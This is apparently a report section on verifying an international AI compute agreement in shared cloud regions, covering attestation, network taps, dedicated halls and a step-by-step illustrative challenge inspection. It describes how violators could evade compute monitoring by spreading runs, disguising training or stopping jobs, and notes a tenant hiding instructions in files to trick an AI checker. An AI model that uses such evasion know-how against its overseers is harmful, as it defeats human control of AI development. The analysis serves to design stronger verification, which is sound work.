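An unrelated tenant might prefer to show what software it is running and keep its data out of the checking room. Many of the invented region's AI tenants could use this method, because their bills alone can't show that they stayed under the lower limits in MIRI's draft.

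Confidential computing makes this possible in principle. The processor encrypts a tenant's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so the provider can operate the machine without reading what is on it. In a process called attestation, the chip computes a fingerprint of a program when it starts and can later sign a statement containing that fingerprint. The signing key is unique to the chip, and a certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the key is genuine. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, points out that processors, AI chips and network chips can already make such signed statements.

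*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes how an auditor could use the same procedure. (TEEs, or trusted execution environments, are the protected areas inside such chips.) Suppose a hospital uses an AI program to read X-rays. Reviewers first examine the program's source code, confirm that it can only run a finished model, and publish the fingerprint of the approved version. An inspector later sends the hospital's server a fresh random number. The chip returns a signed statement containing the program's fingerprint and the random number, which proves that the statement is new. If the fingerprint is on the approved list, the inspector can move on without seeing any X-rays or the hospital's name.

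A tenant that legally trains small models would need a different program, one that counts its own operations and reports only whether the total is below the limit. Such a program is harder to review, and companies may not want to show anyone their training code. A reviewer whom both sides accept could examine the code in confidence, but someone would still have to confirm that the running program was built from it.

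The fingerprint must cover everything that affects what the program does. If a setting outside it can turn training on, the approved fingerprint proves very little. The security company Trail of Bits found that omissions like this were a major source of weaknesses in WhatsApp's private AI system, which uses the same technique. For the same reason, a general-purpose program that runs whatever code the tenant supplies would be a poor candidate for approval.

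A larger gap is undeclared work. An accurate statement from one virtual machine doesn't rule out a second, hidden one on the same hardware. Gloria Z estimates that 1% of the capacity of a data center with 10,000 chips could exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in about 100 days. Attestation can therefore show what the hospital's program is, but not that the provider has accounted for every chip in the hall. Aarne proposes extending signed statements to the whole data center and linking them to tamper-evident cameras and door records. Most of the parts for this exist, but there are no common standards that an agreement could cite.

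### Trusting a rival's chips

Attestation moves the inspector's trust from the cloud provider to the chip's manufacturer. Anyone with the manufacturer's certifying keys could create a valid-looking statement for a program that never ran, even without the chip. Nvidia, AMD and Intel, the main makers of chips with these features, are all American. A Chinese inspector in Virginia would have to believe that none of them would help the US government deceive China. An American inspector would have the same problem with a Chinese-made chip in Shanghai.

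Cankaya considers it nearly impossible for rival states to trust the same complex chip and advises researchers to give the idea much lower priority. Experimenters have sabotaged a chip by changing only the trace elements in its silicon, which adds no parts and is almost invisible even under an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The tap and checking-room design avoids this problem by comparing machines that each side trusts separately. Both sides need to trust only the simple optical parts, which they can examine together.

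Gloria Z agrees that the manufacturers' keys are a serious problem but is more optimistic. Companies such as Apple and Google already sell or develop private AI services based on these protections, so they have commercial reasons to fix them. Open chip designs are beginning to appear in ordinary products, and an agreement could require signatures from several parties instead of one manufacturer. Neither change alone would prove that a factory had built the chip to the published design.

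Researchers have repeatedly bypassed the protections in these chips, and a state that has the machines in its own buildings is well placed to use the same methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that security features inside chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method, but it lists untrusted suppliers among the severe obstacles and warns that insecure chips may need replacing.

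For unrelated tenants, the answer depends on whom the inspectors suspect. A tenant acting alone can't forge the chip's signature without breaking the chip, so a good attestation is strong evidence when the suspect is a rogue customer. It is much weaker if the host government controls both the building and the chip's manufacturer. Inspectors could still use the attestation to decide which racks to examine first, as long as they sampled some of the cleared ones by another method. The signatures also depend on cryptography, so providers would have to replace any method that the recent discoveries affect.

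### Proofs without a checking room

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the room. Such a proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For example, the provider could prove that a particular committed model produced a particular committed answer, without any foreign computer processing the bank customer's question.

The proofs still take a lot of computation. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which needed 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, one chip could produce about 108 proofs a day. Proving every answer would be impractical, but 28 chips could produce the 3,000 random checks needed each day to detect a false-record rate of 0.1%. For a model a hundred times larger, the same number of checks would take about 280 chips, if proving time kept growing as it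 did in the experiments.

These figures are for inference, so they don't show the overhead of proving what happened in a training run. Current systems usually require the operator to reveal the model's general design, though not its weights, and the systems calculate with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals. The taps would still be needed, because a proof about a record is useful only if the verifier knows that the record is real.

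### If nobody installed the taps

A tap can't fingerprint traffic that has already passed, so it has to be in place beforehand. Cankaya wants the equipment to be deployable in weeks or months, which would be quick for new infrastructure but far too slow once an inspection has begun. Any agreement that relied on checking rooms would therefore have to make taps a condition of operating a declared AI cluster.

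Commitments are still useful at an unprepared site, because computing a hash takes only ordinary software. On the first day, the provider could hash its control-plane history, its power and network logs, and the suspected tenant's stored files, and give the inspectors the hashes. The inspectors could then detect any change the provider made to these records during the inspection. The hashes wouldn't prove that the records were true when they were hashed, and they wouldn't cover files the tenant had already deleted.

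Inspectors could also bring a temporary checking room and rerun work the tenant has saved. If the tenant supplied two successive saved copies of an unfinished model, along with the code and data used between them, computers in the room could repeat that stretch of training, check that it turns the first copy into the second, and count the operations. A tenant running a lawful chatbot could have samples of its past answers rerun in the same way. This works best for an innocent tenant that has kept good records and is willing to provide the keys. A guilty tenant would probably fail to produce the important files, and successfully rerunning the files it did supply wouldn't rule out other work.

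Attestation helps if the tenant was already using confidential computing when the inspectors arrived. Otherwise the tenant would generally have to restart its machines to turn confidential computing on, so inspectors should preserve the evidence before asking a suspected tenant for an attestation. An unrelated tenant could restart at a convenient time, but its attestation would cover only what it ran afterwards.

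Once the evidence is safe, inspectors can at least make sure the suspected job doesn't secretly continue. One way is to fill a machine's memory with random data and then request randomly chosen pieces of it. If the machine returns them correctly and quickly enough, and has no fast connection to other storage, it has no room left for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for a whole pod's working memory and hours for its built-in storage drives.

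The methods that need the least preparation involve people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists interviews, whistleblower programs and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, and predicts that it will remain possible to evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. A large job needs engineers to assign the servers, move the data and restart the machines that fail. Inspectors could interview them separately about the 512 suspected servers and compare their accounts with the hashed records. The questions needn't involve any other customer. How useful the answers are depends on how many people know about the job and how loyal they are to whoever ordered it.

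## Would it be simpler to keep large AI work out of shared halls?

Taps, checking rooms and narrow scopes are ways to inspect one customer without exposing others. An agreement could instead require large AI jobs to run in halls with no other customers. Inspectors in such a hall couldn't come across a hospital's database, and the provider couldn't cite the hospital as a reason to keep them out.

Separation can mean keeping AI chips apart from ordinary computers, or keeping one large AI customer apart from all the others. MIRI's draft focuses mainly on the first, which would help customers who share a hall less than it seems.

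### What MIRI's draft would move

Article V of the draft gives governments 120 days to bring every cluster above the 16-chip limit into declared, monitored facilities, which Scher and colleagues call consolidation. Each government would also submit a register of the chips' locations, types, serial numbers and connections, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval from the agreement's technical body. If a country kept its chips at too many sites to monitor, that body could order it to use fewer.

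A large data center could stay where it is, under private ownership. Smaller clusters might have to move into a larger data center, and their owners would use them remotely. The drafters don't consider this much of a burden because cloud customers already work that way. But consolidation can create the shared halls that make inspections difficult. For example, a clinic with three eight-chip H100 servers in its basement would exceed the limit and might have to send them to a commercial data center, where it would share space with many other customers for the first time.

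The drafters ask governments not to mix AI chips with other computers because mixing them could make it harder to verify what the chips are doing. They cite START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which banned keeping intercontinental missiles at space-launch sites. But this separation would not move the 299 unrelated tenants in the invented region out of the building, because they all rent AI servers.

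Once the chips are in declared facilities, the first step in monitoring would be to determine whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. The drafters hope that tamper-resistant controls on the chips will later allow fewer inspections, and perhaps make consolidation unnecessary. They cite an estimate that strong versions of these controls would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress in the year after it.

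Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and found that only MIRI's draft included consolidation. They see a practical advantage in consolidation because the operator can cut the power to all the chips in a facility from one point if monitoring fails. Their study doesn't consider legal or commercial obstacles, which would be serious in a shared region. Cutting the power there would stop the work of 299 innocent customers, so a government would hesitate to do it, but would be much more willing to shut down a hall with one tenant.

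### A hall or pod of its own

A narrower rule would apply only to jobs above a certain size. The provider would have to give each one its own pod or hall, with a separate power meter and separate external network connections.

Giving a large AI job its own hall would make training easier to recognize from power readings. A building-wide meter combines the suspected job's power use with everyone else's, but in a separate hall the job would account for all the power used for AI.

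Separate network connections would keep other tenants' data away from the tap. The suspected tenant's storage is in a different building, so the storage would have to move into the hall or send its data past the tap.

The main cost of a separate hall is idle capacity. A hall in the invented region holds 750 servers and the job needs 512, which leaves 238 empty. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the provider would lose about $33 million a year. Renting those servers to other customers would make the hall shared again. Setting aside pods instead of a whole hall would waste less, since the job would exactly fill two pods of 256 servers, but a job of 520 servers would need a third pod and leave 248 servers idle. The provider could use the spare servers for its own work, though inspectors would then have to check that work too.

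Scheduling would also become less flexible. A provider can normally replace a failed server with any suitable spare in the building, but with separate halls it would need spares in each. A tenant whose job grew past the size limit would have to stop the job and move it to another hall.

Many providers have no empty hall to offer. Shah and Feldman report that data center vacancies have been near zero for three years, while several US states are pushing to stop or limit construction. A provider might have to evict dozens of small customers to make room for one large one.

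Some AI developers might want a separate hall anyway. Shah and Feldman point out that researchers regularly find flaws in virtualization software, AI chips and even cooling systems, and that some of these flaws let one tenant see into another's environment. A company whose model is worth billions might pay extra to avoid sharing a hall, which would cover part of the cost.

### The American rule on model weights

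In January 2025, the US government adopted a narrower form of separation. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, set conditions under which approved companies could receive American AI chips for data centers abroad. The rule, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025), gave these companies until January 15, 2026, to start keeping the weights of the most advanced models on devices that no other organization used or stored data on. The controls covered only certain models whose developers had not released the weights, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*.

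This would have made weights harder to steal but done little for an inspection, because other customers' servers could still be in the next rack. Another provision in the rule is more relevant to a separate hall. Companies had to work out how quickly data could leave through each connection that gave access to the weights. If someone could extract the weights in six months or less, the connection had to be a narrow interface, such as one that only let customers run the model. For a 200-gigabyte model, the six-month limit works out to about 100 kilobits a second, which is far too slow for a busy chatbot. An inspectorate that wanted to keep a finished model in a hall would therefore have to control what kind of data left as well as how fast.

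In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The department called the policies behind it "ill-conceived and counterproductive". A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the audit office of the US Congress, noted that the rule was still legally in effect. The department formally rescinded most of it on November 19, 2026, including the category that defined controlled model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

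The new rule may lead some providers to divide their halls by customers' nationality. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, and several linked data centers can count as one. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves these customers. Dividing halls this way wouldn't help an inspector much, because a hall reserved for Chinese companies could still have a hundred tenants.

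### Agreeing on access before anyone is accused

A dedicated hall has one provider and one tenant, so an inspectorate could negotiate access with both before the tenant moved in. The tenant could accept inspections of its own machines as a condition of the lease, without needing the consent of 299 other companies. The three parties could agree on the route to the hall, the records the provider must freeze, the engineers who must be on call, and the equipment inspectors may not see. They could install the power meter and network taps at the same time.

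The AI Diffusion Rule shows how a government can get companies to agree to this. A company that wanted approval had to let American officials review its records, including on site, and cooperate with audits of its facilities. If it broke the conditions, it could lose its approval and its supply of chips. An AI agreement could offer the same bargain, with an international inspectorate in place of the Commerce Department. The bargain would work best on companies that can't get equivalent chips elsewhere and would put little pressure on a government whose country makes its own.

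The rule also shows how much companies may have to disclose under such a bargain. Companies with approval for a single country had to give the US government a list of their current customers twice a year. An inspectorate wouldn't need that list for a hall with one tenant, and an access agreement could exclude it.

### Easier to inspect, easier to attack

Scher and colleagues want concentrated sites partly because other governments could watch them more easily and disable them if a country tried to build a superintelligence. The parallel treaty text from If Anyone Builds It uses "destroy" where their paper uses "disable". A government deciding whether to sign might see the chip register as a list of targets. Companies with machines at those sites would also have more to lose from a single fire, power failure or act of sabotage.

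Separation would protect customers who don't use AI chips. The drafters chose not to require that AI sites be far from cities, partly because they think governments could shut the sites down without much collateral damage. That is plausible for a building that contains only AI servers, but much less so for a cloud region where the same power supply runs hospital databases and payment systems.

An AI site's distance from military bases also matters. Shah and Feldman recall that in 2024 the US government, fearing surveillance by China, closed a Chinese-owned computing site in Wyoming because it was close to a nuclear missile base. Chinese inspectors visiting a data center near that base would cause similar alarm. Governments could avoid some disputes by declaring AI sites well away from military ones, but moving existing data centers would be expensive.

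### The halls the rule would leave alone

Large, conspicuous sites already hold part of the world's AI capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 2025 data from the research group Epoch AI, which had located facilities holding about three million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or 15%. Epoch AI looked only for sites big enough to verify from public sources, so the share at large sites is probably higher. These figures are chip counts and don't show how much training takes place on single-tenant campuses.

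Where large training runs happen today is a poor guide to where they would happen under a ban. Scher and Thiergart expect these runs to take place in a few big data centers as long as the runs are legal. Under a ban, they expect violators to work covertly, for instance by spreading a run across many smaller sites. A company planning a forbidden run would have good reason to avoid the dedicated halls, which have meters and taps, and rent servers in the shared halls that the rule treated as harmless.

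A size limit would slow such a company only slightly unless the limit were very low. The table shows how long one customer would need to reach 10^24 operations using the largest rental allowed in a shared hall, at the efficiency assumed in MIRI's draft.

| Largest rental allowed in a shared hall | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|
| 48 servers (384 H100s) | About 30 days |
| 8 servers (64 H100s) | About six months |
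| 4 servers (32 H100s) | About a year |
| 2 servers (16 H100s) | About two years |

The average unrelated tenant in the invented region rents eight servers. A limit of four would push many ordinary customers into supervised halls, which they would have to share because most couldn't afford a whole hall or pod. A limit of 48 would spare most of them but would let a violator finish in a month. The violator could also combine accounts, since 11 customers with 48 servers each would have more than the 512 servers in the suspected job. MIRI's draft would restrict research into training methods that work across unmonitored sites, but engineers would still know the existing methods.

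Removing all AI chips from ordinary halls would be a stronger rule. A violator could no longer rent the servers and would have to smuggle them in. Inspectors wouldn't have to find out what the chips were doing, because an undeclared cluster above the limit would itself be a violation.

An ordinary cloud building would still be a good place to hide AI servers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes a data center from other buildings. A cloud building already has that equipment, so a few racks of smuggled AI servers wouldn't make it look different. Getting the chips might not be hard for a government. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million of the 20.2 million chips to a particular company, and a forbidden run needs only a few hundred chips.

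Inspectors would therefore still need a right to enter ordinary halls, but those visits could be much less intrusive than inspecting a shared AI hall. To check for smuggled chips, inspectors would have to look briefly inside a random selection of servers, and they wouldn't need to know who was renting them.

<!-- Note to editor: (1) The researcher asked you to decide whether the MIRI paper's Article VII may be used, because the web page for it was refused with an instruction not to seek it elsewhere. I saw no decision, so I did not draw on Article VII. Chip-use verification here comes from the paper's main text and Article V notes, and the lighter access for sensitive facilities is missing. (2) The supplied text of Scher and Thiergart does not include their proposal for AI-only sites away from military sites, so I did not attribute it to them. (3) The pages gave no figure for the share of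 large training on dedicated campuses. -->

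## How would a short-notice inspection of a shared region run, step by step?

This inspection is an illustration, since no government has carried out one like it. It takes place in the invented region, where 300 tenants rent 3,000 servers with eight H100 chips each. One tenant rents 512 of the servers and has declared that they run a chatbot that answers a bank's customers. Another government suspects that the servers are training a forbidden model. The rules come from MIRI's draft, with additions from the chemical convention where the draft has gaps. The inspection runs once at a site without network taps and once at a site where inspectors installed taps months earlier.

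### Getting approval

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the requesting government applies to the Executive Council, whose first two members, the United States and China, each have a veto. The draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision, and the 24 hours for opening the site start only when the Council calls for the inspection, so a member could delay for weeks without refusing.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it within 12 hours, and the council's discussions may not delay the inspectors. *Article X*, the parallel treaty text from If Anyone Builds It, requires a majority instead of consensus. A majority of a two-member council is still both members, so this version would help only on a larger council.

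The draft also has a dispute procedure, in which the accused government must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The chemical convention allows ten days for an explanation, and Scher and colleagues think even five may be too long. Asking for an explanation would warn the suspect, so in this illustration the requesting government asks for an inspection straight away.

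A region of this size would already be under continuous monitoring as a declared facility. Article VII of the draft would let the agreement's technical body arrange for declared work to be rerun there without a challenge inspection, though either Council member could veto the body's decisions. Because some tenants are government agencies, the host might claim the more limited physical access that the draft allows at facilities important to national security. In this example, the host accepts a full inspection, perhaps because it believes the tenant acted alone.

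### How far the job gets before anyone enters

At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 4,096 H100s perform 4,096 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4, or about 1.6 × 10^18, operations a second. They would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 in about 7.1 days. The draft assumes the chips run at half of their faster 8-bit speed, which would take just under three days. The table shows how much of the run could be completed under each timetable if the job starts when the notice arrives.

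| Timetable | Hours after notice | Share of 10^24 at 40% of 16-bit speed | Share at the draft's assumed speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical rules, undeclared site | 120 | 70% | Over 100%; the job passes the limit after about 68 hours |
| Chemical rules, declared site | 39 | 23% | 57% |
| MIRI's draft, after approval | 24 | 14% | 35% |
| Provider stalls the job in the first hour | 1 | 0.6% | 1.5% |

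The 120 hours are the 12 hours' notice plus the 108 hours the host may take after the team reaches the country. At a declared chemical plant, the host has 24 hours to bring the team to the perimeter, and the briefing may last at most three hours, according to the rules on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

A real job would probably have started before the notice. If it had already run for three days at the slower speed, it would pass the limit about 99 hours after the notice, before the chemical rules for undeclared sites required the host to admit anyone. Shortening the wait for entry helps, but stalling the job in the first hour helps much more.

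### At a site without taps

As soon as the Council calls for the inspection, the host orders the provider to preserve the evidence. The provider freezes the suspected tenant's files and servers and keeps the whole campus's control-plane history, logs and security-camera recordings. Such cameras are already standard in data centers, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The provider then sends hashes of these records to the inspectorate. The records identify all 300 tenants, but at this point only the provider can read them.

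Switching off the suspected servers would stall the job, but it would also erase their memory and cut off the bank's chatbot. Article VII of the draft would allow a gentler method by letting the technical body limit the speed of connections between chips. If the provider slowed the links between the tenant's servers, a chatbot that fits on one server could keep answering questions, while a training run across all 512 would become extremely slow or crash. One server alone would need about ten years to reach 10^24 operations at the 40% rate. The provider should secure the tenant's saved models before slowing the links, since a crash could destroy whatever is in memory. A chatbot spread over several servers would also slow down, so the provider might have to leave small groups of servers connected. The other 299 tenants shouldn't notice any change.

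During the 24 hours before entry, officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. The chemical rules exempt people and their private cars, which would be a mistake here because a drive holding a 200-gigabyte model fits in a pocket. A search could expose another customer's data if, for example, a technician were leaving with a failed drive from a hospital's system. The officials should record the drive's serial number and seal the drive without reading it. The provider can then use its maintenance records to show where the drive came from.

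When the inspectors enter, they negotiate the scope with the host and the provider. The provider shows them a floor plan that marks every server as "suspected" or "other". The plan doesn't label the other servers with customer codes, because inspectors could use the codes to add up how much each tenant rents. The inspectors learn the layout and capacity of the halls, which the provider may consider secret, but not which tenants are in them. To extend the scope, the inspectors must show a link to the suspected job.

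The requesting government's observer could undermine these precautions. Under the chemical rules, the observer may talk to their embassy throughout the inspection, and the team must keep the observer informed of its findings. In this illustration, the observer stays out of the halls and receives only the agreed test results.

Next, the inspectors count the machines. At four servers to a rack, the region has 750 racks. If a pair of inspectors needs two minutes per rack, five pairs can finish in five hours. They compare the count with the chip register that the draft requires. Scher and Thiergart propose also checking the chips' unique identifiers to confirm that the right chips are present. Inspectors would normally have to switch a server off to read the labels inside, so they do this for only a few machines, mostly servers that are between customers. However, servers running a hidden job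 would never be between customers, so the sample must include some that are in use, and the provider must give their tenants time to move. The inspectors learn nothing about any tenant's work from this check.

They then examine the suspected tenant's work. Computers in a temporary checking room rerun some of the chatbot's saved answers and any saved stretches of training. This step exposes the bank's customers more than any other outsiders, because the reruns use their questions. The inspectors outside the room see only whether each rerun matched the original.

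### How many servers to test

If the inspectors trust the provider's floor plan, they can concentrate on the 512 marked servers. If they don't, parts of the job could be anywhere, and they have to choose servers at random from all 3,000. Suppose that *K* of the region's *N* servers are running the job, that the inspectors test *n* different servers, and that the test is never wrong. The chance of missing the job is then:

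(*N* − *K*)/*N* × (*N* − *K* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … , with *n* terms

If 512 of the 3,000 servers are in the job and inspectors test 25 at random, the chance that they miss the job entirely is 0.9% (2,488/3,000 × 2,487/2,999 and so on, for 25 factors). About 21 of the 25 tested servers would belong to unrelated tenants, probably about 20 different ones.

Finding a smaller job takes far more tests. The table's last column assumes that the test has a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

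| Servers running the job | Tests for a 95% chance of finding it | Unrelated servers tested | Innocent servers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 16 | 13 | 0.07 |
| 49 | 177 | 174 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 511 | 508 | 2.5 |

Cankaya's simpler formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, gives 561 tests for the 16-server job instead of 511, because it allows for picking the same server twice. If the tenants are all about the same size, 508 unrelated servers would belong to roughly 250 of the 299 other customers. At ten minutes a server, one team could test 25 servers in about four hours, but testing 511 would take 85 hours, and the chemical rules limit the whole inspection to 84.

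A bigger region would make this worse. To find 16 servers among 30,000, inspectors would still have to test about 17% of the total, or roughly 5,100. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) found the same pattern in a plan for sampling chips across a whole country's stockpile. Inspectors would have to sample a roughly fixed fraction of the chips, and that fraction was larger for smaller training runs. An inspectorate about the size of the IAEA could do the work for runs of at least 10^25 operations, which is ten times MIRI's limit.

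Inspectors could also spread the tests over time. A 16-server job needs about 228 days to reach 10^24 operations at the 40% rate. If routine inspectors tested 25 random servers every two weeks, they would have an 88% chance of finding the job before it finished. They would test about 400 servers in all, so the total intrusion would not be much smaller. But each visit would affect at most 25 customers, and no government would have to accuse another.

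A lower chance of detection may sometimes be enough. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography that secret cheating is deterred when the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty for getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. One visit with 25 tests has about a one-in-eight chance of finding the 16-server job. That might deter a cloud company that could lose its supply of chips, but perhaps not a government that expects a decisive military advantage.

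### Why the real odds are worse

These figures assume the job stays on the same servers. A sample of 25 would include about four of the suspected job's 512 servers, so a provider that saw the list in advance could hide the job by emptying only those four, which might take seconds. The inspectors should therefore learn each server's number only when they are ready to test it, and the provider should stop all moves in the region until they finish. If about 180 servers normally pass from one customer to another each day, a four-hour stop would delay about 30 of those transfers.

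The tenant could also stop the job when the notice arrives. A test of current activity would then find nothing, however many servers the inspectors tried. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes that inspectors look for snapshots of a model stored on the chips, which could reveal training after it had ended. Ordinary chips don't keep such snapshots, so at a site without taps the inspectors would have to rely on logs, saved files and interviews.

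A weak test can miss a disguised job. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier caught some unfamiliar disguises only about half the time. If a test has a 50% chance of recognizing the job on each server, the chance that 25 tests miss the 512-server job rises from 0.9% to about 11%. For the 16-server job, 511 tests would have only a 76% chance of finding it, and inspectors would need about 1,020 tests to get back to 95%.

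Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the tests are independent. All the job's servers would probably use the same disguise. If the disguise gets past the test on one server, it may do so on all of them, and testing more of them would add little.

False alarms matter more when the hidden job is smaller. In a sample of 511, the inspectors would expect to find two or three servers running the 16-server job and to wrongly flag two or three others. An alarm would be about as likely to be false as true, and if there were no hidden job, every alarm would be false. The 0.5% false-alarm rate is also an assumption. At the 3% rate Rahman and Tajdari measured for their classifier, the inspectors would wrongly flag about 15 servers.

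### At a site with taps

The provider preserves its records and slows the suspected job as before, but now the tenant can't protect itself by stopping the job. The inspectorate already has hashes of the previous months' traffic, so it can start checking random records during the 24 hours before its team enters. To complete 3,000 checks in that time, the checking room would have to process about two a minute.

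In this region, the taps sit on cables that serve only the suspected tenant's servers, so the checks don't select other tenants' traffic. People outside the room see only which records passed.

Some checks require judgment, such as deciding whether a program is really a chatbot. Cankaya describes a method called Agentic Witnessing, in which an AI model reads private files and can return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". This reveals much less than a written explanation would. But a tenant could hide instructions in its files that trick the model into giving the wrong answer, so the model should also be tested in the room with files whose correct answer both sides know.

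The inspectors still have to enter the halls, because a tap can't record traffic on a cable that bypasses it. They count the chips and check randomly chosen servers for undeclared cables. At two minutes per server, five pairs of inspectors could check 511 servers in about three and a half hours. Unlike a test for training, checking the cables would reveal nothing about what the roughly 250 tenants were doing. It also wouldn't interrupt their work.

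Even with taps, one finished model disguised as chatbot answers would probably go undetected in 3,000 checks, and the chips may have had spare capacity not accounted for in the records. If technical faults caused one honest record in 1,000 to fail, the same checks would also produce about three mismatches.

### Dealing with an unclear result

Suppose inspectors at the site without taps test 511 servers and get alarms on three unrelated ones. They first retest all three with different equipment. If the second test has the same 0.5% false-alarm rate and its errors are independent of the first test's, only about one innocent server in 40,000 would fail both. One of the three passes, and the inspectors leave it alone.

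The second server fails again because its tenant, a drug company, is legally training a small model. A neutral checker, whom both governments approved in advance, then looks at the provider's records for that server alone. The company has rented eight servers for six weeks, enough for at most 23% of 10^24 operations at the draft's assumed speed. Its servers have exchanged no traffic with the suspected tenant's. The checker also confirms that the company has the approval required for runs above 10^22 operations. The inspectors learn only that the server is cleared, while the checker learns the company's name and the size of its rental.

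The third server has exchanged large amounts of data with the suspected tenant's machines, which justifies extending the inspection to it and to the other servers on the same account. The checker first asks for the account's payment records and, if the hardware can provide one, a signed statement of which program is running. The account's data goes into the checking room only if these don't explain the traffic. At each step, the tenant can clear itself and end the disclosure.

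The chemical convention has useful rules for choosing such a checker. Its inspection teams may not include nationals of the requesting or inspected state. When a government finds another's explanation inadequate, the council can ask for a group of experts to examine the available information and report on the facts. MIRI's draft requires both sides to approve the inspectors but doesn't exclude either side's nationals. It lets the Council ask the technical body for recommendations and closed technical sessions, where a neutral checker could speak.

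The inspection may not resolve the suspected tenant's case. The tenant might say that its servers were processing documents in bulk, which can resemble training, and that it no longer has the keys to the files. At a site with taps, the inspectors could treat the missing data as a failed check. Without taps, they couldn't tell whether the tenant was lying or had just kept poor records.

Article VII of the draft requires hardware to stay switched off if the technical body can't get enough assurance about its use. In a shared region, the agreement should apply this only to the servers whose use remains in doubt, and only after inspectors have preserved the evidence. Keeping the suspected 4,096 chips idle would cost about $200,000 a day at the assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, so someone would also have to set a date for reviewing the decision.

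The Council would struggle to settle the dispute. MIRI's summary of the draft describes it as a possible "neutral arbitrator", but if the United States or China is accused, that country would also be one of the two arbitrators. Once the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make a country give up hardware or call for sanctions. But its decisions require consensus, so the accused member could block that finding.

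The other government might then act alone. Article XII of the draft would allow a country to take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes, on credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. These are meant as a last resort, and the Council reviews them only afterwards. Countries must minimize harm to civilians and essential services where practical, which would be difficult in a building where hospitals and banks also keep their servers. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating over ambiguous technical evidence. Inspectors should therefore be able to report a verdict of "unresolved" and state exactly which checks failed or never took place.

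### The report, and what the neighbors are owed

Chemical inspectors submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their office. The inspected state receives a draft of the final report within 20 days and can identify confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons that it does not want circulated. Detailed evidence goes into an appendix that stays with the inspectorate.

MIRI's draft gives less protection at this stage. Inspectors may pass on to the Council only what is relevant to the agreement, but the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, including inspection results, unfiltered. If the inspectors' notes about the drug company reached the technical body, both governments would get them. The notes and raw measurements on unrelated tenants should therefore stay at the site, under both sides' seals, until the dispute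 is over. The provider should then destroy them in front of the inspectors. The inspectors can report, without identifying any tenant, that they tested 508 unrelated servers, flagged three and cleared two.

The tenants should learn more. The provider can eventually tell each affected customer which of that customer's servers the inspectors tested, what the test measured and whether any of the customer's data entered the checking room. It could send the other tenants a short notice that nobody tested their servers.

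This notice also matters for compensation, because a company can't claim for a leak it doesn't know about. For chemical inspections, American rules that appear alongside the U.S. Code's *Ex. Ord. No. 13128* (1999) already let a company sue the US government if inspectors take or disclose its trade secrets. The company must first present enough evidence to support its claim, and the government must then disprove it. The court considers, among other things, how valuable the information was and whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. The government can't use sovereign immunity, states' usual protection from lawsuits, as a defense.

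A similar law could cover cloud tenants, but it would need to work faster. Under the U.S. Code, a company must give a year's notice before filing this kind of claim in the Court of Federal Claims, while the government seeks redress through diplomacy. A start-up that had lost its only model might not survive that long. Few tenants would sue over a server that was down for an hour, so an agreement could set a fixed payment for interruptions. The host could pay it at once and recover the money from the requesting government if the Council found the request abusive. The chemical convention already lets its council consider charging a state for an abusive inspection.
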